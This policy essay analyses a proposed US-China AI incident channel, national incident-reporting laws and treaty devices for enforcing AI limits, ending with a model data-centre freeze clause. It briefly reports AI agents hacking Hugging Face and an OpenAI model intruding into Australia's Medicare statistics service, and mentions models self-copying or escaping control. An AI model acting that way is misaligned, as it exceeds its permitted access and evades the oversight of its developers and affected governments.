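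The US and China could move so fast because they agreed on very little. The White House and China's State Council each published a sentence promising to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints both versions. The American version uses "SI", short for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", where the Chinese version uses "AI". They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

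In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The table shows what the two governments had made public about the channel by early December.

| Question | What they have said | What is open |
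|---|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes, both agreed in September | When it opens |
| What triggers an alert? | A "serious" incident, according to Bessent | A shared definition or list of examples |
| Who sends and receives it? | Nothing | The agencies and contact points |
| How fast? | Promptly, according to Bessent | A deadline |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side can ask questions, offer help or must hold back while it checks the facts |

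EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The threshold for reporting has already shifted in American descriptions of the proposal. In September it covered incidents that could threaten national security, according to Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026). By November Bessent was describing alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models, according to a summary of his speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two versions would cover different events. When a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, that was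 surely a serious incident involving an American model, but Washington could have decided that it didn't threaten national security. The November wording could also cover incidents that China knows nothing about, because anyone can download and run many of the best Chinese models. Criminals in a third country could use one to attack a hospital, for example.

### What Shenzhen added

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The next day, Bessent listed human involvement in military decisions among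 the meeting's achievements, but the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne does not mention the incident channel.

Some reports went further and announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the phrase came from Trump's NBC interview, and he added that the leaders hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent described something narrower and more definite. The safest reading is that Trump was summarizing a conversation, since the phrase doesn't identify anything either government has to do.

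Trump also remained opposed to strong rules. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the meeting he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In September he had said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position too. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the September remarks from Bloomberg.

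An alert channel fits these views better than any other AI obligation, because a president can promise to answer an alert without regulating anyone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

Chinese officials have not always answered American calls during a crisis. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Penalties would have done little to help in either case, but a rule that someone must acknowledge every message within an hour, with regular test messages, might have helped.

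### Who would tell the government?

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines a popular model for the channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The centers are open day and night and exchange short messages in fixed formats, mostly to carry out arms control treaties. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks fixed formats would be useful for AI because they would force the US and Chinese governments to work out technical and organisational details.

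A government knows when it moves its own missiles, but it may not know about an incident at a private AI company. Private companies run the most advanced AI models, and Al-Sayed points out that the US government has largely relied on them to share information voluntarily. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because the companies reported them. An American official could therefore give China an honest but incorrect answer about an incident.

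Domestic reporting laws could fill much of this gap. The table compares three.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
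| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents" | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay". The exact deadlines are in the code of practice.

These laws have penalties, although California's are small. California's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The maximum European fine is at least fifteen times as large.

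The deadlines are also too long for a crisis channel. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would want an explanation within hours. A developer in California could wait 15 days to report it unless someone was in imminent danger, and the report would go to the state's emergency services office, which has no duty to tell the American officials who would have to respond to Beijing. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, set shorter deadlines. Most network operators have four hours to report a major incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. But the rules aren't specific to AI, and Chinese regulators don't have to share the reports with Washington.

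### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records linked to individual patients. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. In a November article on Australia's plans for tougher AI rules, Information Age reported that the prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

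For about three months, the people running the service didn't know about the intrusion, so they couldn't fix the weakness the model had used or check whether criminals had found it too. Logs also become harder to use over time. The delay didn't help OpenAI either, since a prompt report of a minor breach would probably have caused much less anger than the discovery that a foreign company had kept an intrusion from the government or failed to notice it.

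The existing duties cover almost none of this case. Most of California's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, so an intrusion into a statistics service probably wouldn't count. If it did, OpenAI would have owed the report to California rather than Australia. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but in this case that organisation didn't know about it. A channel between the American and Chinese governments wouldn't help the Australian government either.

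The nuclear convention is better on this point because it requires a government to warn every state that an accident may physically affect. An AI agreement could copy that rule by requiring the developer's government to notify any country whose systems a model has entered, whether or not that country is a party to the agreement.

A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the breach soon after it happened. All three laws count the deadline from when the developer discovers an incident or decides that one has occurred, so a careless company gets more time than a careful one. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to look for incidents, for instance by keeping records of what AI agents do outside the company's network and reviewing them within a few days.

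### When reporting pays

A government that reports its accidents while its rival hides them mostly suffers more embarrassment, whereas obeying a training limit while the rival cheats may leave it permanently behind. Reporting may even benefit the government, because a warning can prevent retaliation and bring help in containing the damage.

Whether a government reports depends on a few quantities. Let B be the cost of being blamed for the incident, X the extra cost if others find out that the government hid it, H the value of the help and calm that a report would bring, and d the chance that others would discover the incident anyway. Reporting is worth H − B. Hiding costs d × (B + X) on average. So the government should report if

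H + d × X > (1 − d) × B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blame for an incident (B) is 10, the extra penalty for hiding it (X) is 5 and the value of help (H) is 2. The government will report if the chance of discovery is above about 53%. Doubling the extra penalty, for example by adding a sanction, lowers that threshold to 40%. Starting from the same numbers, halving the blame lowers it to 30%, and tripling the value of help lowers it to about 27%.

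With these numbers, a treaty would get more reports by reducing the blame that follows a report than by punishing failures to report. A large enough sanction would reverse this result, but governments have been unwilling to put any sanction in a reporting treaty, and they can reduce the blame without one.

Aviation encourages reporting by protecting people who report their mistakes. An American pilot who makes an unintentional mistake and reports it to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. California offers more limited protection by keeping AI incident reports out of its public records.

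Reporting fails without enforcement when discovery is unlikely or the blame would be severe. Fallout drifts into other countries, so the Soviet Union could hide Chernobyl for only two days. An AI model that escapes its controls inside a laboratory may leave no trace abroad. If the model belongs to a secret military project, a report would reveal the project, and no plausible amount of help would make up for that. The nuclear convention makes reporting weapons accidents voluntary, which suggests that governments would exempt secret military AI projects anyway.

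Blame is also growing between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. A Chinese official deciding whether to report an accident might reasonably expect the report to be used to argue for tighter restrictions.

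Companies have weaker reasons to report than governments do. If a warning prevents a crisis with China, the whole country benefits, but the developer that caused the incident loses customers and may face lawsuits. Penalties are therefore much more useful against companies than between states. They are also easier to impose, because a government can fine a company in its own territory without anyone else's consent. An agreement could require each party to pass a law that sets a reporting deadline and a serious fine for companies that miss it, without including sanctions for the parties themselves.

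### What the first text needs

An incident agreement can start without sanctions or inspectors, but the sentence the United States and China published in September is too incomplete to change what either country would do in an emergency.

An agreement can start with an imperfect definition of an incident. The American and Chinese governments could copy the International Health Regulations, with a short list of events that always require a report and a few questions for everything else. The list might include a model copying itself outside its developer's control and an AI agent entering another country's critical infrastructure or government systems. For other events, officials could ask whether the incident caused serious harm, whether it could affect another country, whether the developer had lost control of the model, and whether a foreign government could mistake it for an attack. If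 the answer to at least two of these questions was yes, they would have to report the event. A technical group could refine the questions later, and in the meantime both governments would at least be applying the same test.

The agreement also has to name the contact points and set a deadline for the first message, perhaps six hours after the government learns of an incident. That message could be short, since nobody will understand the cause by then. Each side should also be able to ask about incidents it hears of elsewhere and get a first answer within 24 hours, as the WHO can. This right matters most when a government would prefer to say nothing, because a report from journalists, security researchers or intelligence agencies can then start the process.

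Finally, the receiving government could promise not to impose sanctions or new export controls because of a report, provided the report was timely and honest. Neither side could be sure that the other would keep this promise, and Washington could give another reason for a new chip restriction. But each government will have accidents of its own to report, and if it punished the other's first honest report, it could expect to receive no more.

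## Which clauses make states finish what they left open?

A treaty that postpones enforcement can also include a clause that pressures states to settle it later. The main options are a deadline, a condition on signature, a default rule, an expiry date and a schedule of later protocols. Governments have tried all five, with very different results.

### Two deadlines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in March 1970, left the details of verification to later agreements but set deadlines for them. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each country had to start negotiating its safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty taking effect, or by the day it joined if that was later. The agreement had to be in force within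 18 months of the start of talks, which meant early March 1972 for the first members.

IAEA members used the first year to write a model agreement and agreed on it in April 1971. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) explains that the model required each country to declare its nuclear material and then report any changes. That left fairly little for each country to negotiate.

According to the IAEA's *The spread of international safeguards*, by the summer of 1972 the agency had concluded safeguards agreements with 25 of the 73 countries that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three of the 73 were nuclear powers, which the treaty did not require to conclude an agreement, so a little over a third of the others had one. Some of the rest had joined late and had not yet reached their deadline.

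Many were much later than that. Andorra and Angola joined the treaty in 1996, but their agreements took effect only in 2010 (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols*, 2021). Somalia ratified in 1970, but its agreement took effect only in 2026, as did Guinea's (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Coverage was almost complete by May 2023, when only four countries still lacked an agreement, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2024*, published by Hiroshima for Global Peace.

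Most of the latecomers had little or no nuclear material, but North Korea was a dangerous exception. It joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Within months, inspectors found signs that it had understated its plutonium. The treaty set no penalty for missing the deadline. As NTI explains, the IAEA's board can suspend assistance to a country that breaks its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, but these penalties don't cover a country that has no agreement to break.

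A country could also meet the deadline and still cheat. Iraq's agreement took effect on 29 February 1972, just in time. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. The model agreement had concentrated on material that countries declared, and Iraq hadn't declared this programme. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, and almost thirty years later dozens of countries haven't brought it into force. Some also keep the old version of the rules for countries with little nuclear material, which the board revised in 2005. The IAEA can no longer reach any conclusion about whether those countries are complying (IAEA, 2025).

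A deadline in a trade treaty worked much less well. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which took effect with the WTO in January 1995, opened markets such as banking and telecommunications to foreign companies. Several Southeast Asian governments wanted the right to restrict foreign services temporarily if a sudden surge in them hurt domestic firms. In Article X, the member governments promised to negotiate on this "question" and put the results into effect within three years. They missed the deadline and extended it five times by 2004, the last time until the end of a wider round of trade talks that never finished. They still have no agreement.

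| | Nuclear safeguards | Emergency measures in services trade |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | Each country separately | All WTO members, by consensus |
| What the treaty had settled | The duty to accept safeguards, and who would inspect | Only that governments would negotiate |
| Cost of stalling | No nuclear imports from treaty members without safeguards on them | None |
| Result | Late but nearly universal | Nothing |

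Article X also contained an interim rule that made it easier for a government in difficulty to withdraw a promise to open a market. The rule expired after the same three years, so governments that opposed a permanent safeguard got what they wanted by waiting.

A deadline for AI inspections would work better if it followed the nuclear example. The treaty would establish the duty and the inspectorate, and each country would then conclude its own agreement based on a standard text. But the United States and China would still have to approve that text together, and either could stall, as governments did over services. The nuclear powers avoided this problem because Article III didn't apply to them. Governments can also move a deadline, as EU lawmakers did with parts of the AI Act, or miss it by three years, as the ozone parties did with their compliance procedure.

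### A gate before signature

Negotiators can prevent an agreement from taking effect until the missing part is ready. The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without finishing an annex on how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Under the assembly's resolution (WHO, 2025), the agreement opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications, and *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) warns that these could take years.

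Governments missed the annex's May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that they also expanded the task by explicitly requiring legally binding contracts with manufacturers. The ninth round of talks ended in November without an agreement, and governments again promised to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

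The dispute is largely about what else states can leave for later. More than 80 developing countries want standard contracts ready in advance, so that a company using a pathogen sample already owes something in return. Many of these countries shared samples during COVID-19 and then waited longest for vaccines. Under the alternative, Buder reports, the annex would set minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. The European Union and other industrial countries fear that rigid contracts would slow research and drive companies out of the system.

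So far the gate has stalled the agreement. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the European Union's negotiator complaining that the annex was holding the agreement "hostage". Manufacturers have no duty yet to donate at least 10% of their pandemic products or to reserve another 10% for the WHO at cost. If a pandemic started now, governments would have only the resolution's request that they follow the agreement voluntarily.

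It is harder to say whether the gate has sped up the annex, because nobody knows how the talks would have gone without it. Negotiators have shown little sign of haste. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush after the September round. The WHO's director-general has urged negotiators to settle for a workable system that they can improve later, in a speech quoted in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). A fast-growing Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo hasn't broken the deadlock either.

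However, the gate has protected the developing countries' bargaining power, because without it richer countries could have joined the main agreement, taken credit for it and lost interest in the annex.

An AI treaty could use a similar gate by opening its training limit for signature only once the inspection rules were complete. In the earlier break-even calculation, an unenforced agreement was worth 4 a year, and governments needed about a 24% chance each year of adding enforcement. With a gate, nothing is in force during the talks, so the 4 falls to zero and the required annual chance rises to about 47%. The gate would therefore have to roughly double the chance of finishing. A gate makes more sense if an unenforced agreement would do harm. When such an agreement was worth −2 a year, the required chance was 59% without a gate, compared with 47% with one.

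### A default that somebody dislikes

When a contract leaves something out, courts usually fill the gap with what most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that the law sometimes fills it with something the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default. If an American sales contract omits the price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If it omits the quantity, the court generally refuses to enforce it, which amounts to a quantity of zero. Almost no one wants that result, so the parties have a strong reason to write down the quantity, which they can do much more easily than a court can work it out later.

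A treaty can apply a strict rule until governments agree on a replacement. In Fearon's bargaining model, governments settle sooner when they gain more from a deal, and a strict default increases that gain by making failure to agree worse. In the earlier example with an average delay of a year, doubling the gain would cut the delay to six months.

The default, which takes effect if states fail to agree, has to be worse than the missing agreement for every government that can block that agreement. Suppose accepting AI inspections is worth 5 to the United States, and having no inspections and no limits is worth 6. If the default is no inspections and no limits, the United States will stall. If the default is a freeze on new data centres that is worth only 2, the United States will prefer to accept inspections. But if the freeze preserves an American lead and is therefore worth 6, the United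 States will still stall.

The UN Security Council set a strict default when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported that Iran was seriously violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but here it could veto only the decision to keep the old ones lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions but won only four of the council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned in September.

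The default bypassed the veto but didn't restore inspections. Iran had restricted inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. A year later, the European Union said the IAEA still couldn't verify Iran's highly enriched uranium because Iran wouldn't cooperate. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. A default can automatically change a country's legal position, but other governments still have to carry it out.

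### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces governments to decide whether to continue a treaty, and those who want to continue it may have to make concessions. The NPT originally lasted 25 years. At a 1995 conference, governments without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely as part of a package. The package included a commitment to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996 and a call for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. Negotiators completed the test ban treaty on time. The Middle East still has no such zone, and the governments that wanted one can no longer threaten to let the NPT expire.

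Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys the exit terms of arms control and environmental treaties and finds no treaty that specifies when its purpose will have been achieved so that it can end. Finke recommends an AI agreement that limits training compute from the start but leaves the conditions for relaxing the limit to be decided later. A new organisation would spend five years working out those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

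This reverses the order of the ozone treaties, in which governments began with research and added limits later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast to follow that order. Postponing the terms for loosening a limit is also safer than postponing the means of enforcing it, because the limit still applies while governments argue.

But the plan becomes weaker in the fifth year. If extending the agreement requires everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume the race only has to refuse. Finke recognises that developers who expect this could use the last years to prepare. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows the risk. The two governments used its only permitted extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has now expired. An AI agreement would be safer if the limit continued automatically until the parties adopted conditions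 for relaxing it. Some governments would find that harder to sign, since they couldn't be sure the limit would ever end.

Finke would also allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would need time to stay ahead. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. This notice period suits a government that wants to leave, but the remaining members might want longer, because AI time horizons could double in four months at METR's current estimate.

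### Scheduled protocols

Villalobos and Maas would put a timetable for later protocols in the first text. They think an AI convention without strong duties on at least some subjects risks being as ineffective as many earlier frameworks.

A 1980 convention on especially cruel weapons has a stronger requirement than a timetable, because countries can't join it without accepting at least two of its protocols. This stops governments from joining an empty framework, but they can still choose the least demanding protocols. One protocol bans weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and hardly any army used such weapons. The United States joined in 1995 by accepting that protocol and another on mines, and didn't accept the one on incendiary weapons until 2009. An AI convention should therefore make specific protocols compulsory, including one on inspections.

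The timing of the economic benefits that Villalobos and Maas would offer members also matters. If a government gets access to chips or markets as soon as it joins, it can take the benefit and stall on the protocols. The NPT handled this better by barring members from exporting nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to that material. A country that wanted reactor fuel therefore had a reason to accept inspectors with every order. This may partly explain why countries with nothing to import were the slowest to finish their agreements.

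### A model clause

The clause below combines three of these devices, with illustrative numbers. It assumes that the treaty already contains a limit on training compute, which takes effect when the inspection annex does.

An agreement could require each party, within 60 days after it takes effect, to register every AI data centre above 50 megawatts and let the other parties' inspectors count its chips. The parties would have 12 months after it takes effect to adopt an annex on inspecting training runs. If they missed that deadline, no party could let a new data centre of that size begin operating until they adopted the annex. They could suspend this ban only by unanimous vote, and for no more than 90 days in total. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but the registration and chip-counting rules would still apply to it throughout that period, as would the ban, even if the deadline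 for the annex had not passed. Suspending participation would count as giving notice.

The first paragraph is the provisional rule. It requires inspectors only to count, and governments don't have to reveal what the chips are computing. The freeze on construction in the third paragraph is the default. It is a crude safety measure, but each government can largely check compliance from outside, because satellites can photograph large data centres and their cooling equipment.

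If the parties agree on time, they adopt the annex in month ten and the freeze never starts. Inspectors have spent those ten months counting chips, so the training limit takes effect with registers and trained inspectors already in place.

If negotiations deadlock and month twelve passes without an annex, new data centres stand idle. If each costs $40 billion and loses a quarter of its value in a year because newer chips overtake the ones inside, every month of delay costs its owner about $800 million. The owners in both countries would press their governments to finish the annex, but they could also press them to abandon the agreement, which would solve their problem just as well.

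The freeze also lets developers train larger models in the data centres they already have, and it preserves any lead a country has in computing power. If that gave the leading country little reason to finish the agreement, drafters could make the freeze tighten over time, for instance by requiring each party to shut down a tenth of its registered capacity every six months. Developers might respond by building many 49-megawatt sites to stay under the threshold, so the rule would also have to count connected sites as one.

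Suppose the United States gives notice of withdrawal in month eight. It can't open new large data centres for a year. China can keep opening them until the deadline in month twelve, when it has to stop too if the annex fails. Leaving therefore puts the United States at an immediate disadvantage, though a small one if China soon has to stop as well. Inspectors also stay for another year, which would give China time to find out how much computing power the United States has.

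The United States could ignore these terms, but there is some reason to expect it to observe a notice period, since it waited out the required six months before leaving the treaty restricting missile defences in 2002. If it opened new data centres anyway, China would probably notice and could suspend its own obligations. The clause can't keep a determined major power in the agreement. At best, it gives the other side a year's warning before withdrawal takes effect.

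### Why would a reluctant government accept it?

A government powerful enough to block enforcement can also refuse a clause meant to require enforcement. The United States and China would both have to approve the freeze. If either intends never to allow inspections, it will recognize the clause's purpose and demand its removal. On this view, the clause works only on governments that would have finished the annex anyway.

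The best reply is that a government's position can change between signing an agreement and finishing it. In a crisis, both governments may sincerely intend to accept inspections, and each may worry more about the other's sincerity than its own. A government that plans to finish on time expects to lose nothing from the freeze and gets some protection in case its rival stalls. The clause also holds the government to its earlier intention after the fear fades or a new leader takes over. As with other terms that outside experts have already written, neither side has to propose the clause, and asking to delete it would look suspicious.

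China and the United States have both accepted rules of this kind before. China agreed to compulsory arbitration when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, but the convention let the head of an international tribunal appoint the missing arbitrators. The full panel ruled largely against China in 2016. The United States agreed in 1994 that WTO rulings would take effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them.

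Neither country felt bound for long. China ignored the ruling, and the United States began blocking the appointment of WTO appeal judges, which still required consensus. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear a case, so a country that loses can appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect. Drafters should therefore look for every later step at which one government's refusal could stop the process. The freeze in the model clause has few such steps, because it starts on a date and needs no judge, vote or appointment.

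Even so, the reply fails against a government that is already determined to avoid inspections when it signs. That government will insist on a text without the freeze, and frightened negotiators may give in. If they insist on keeping the freeze, they will at least learn of the government's refusal before limiting their own AI development.
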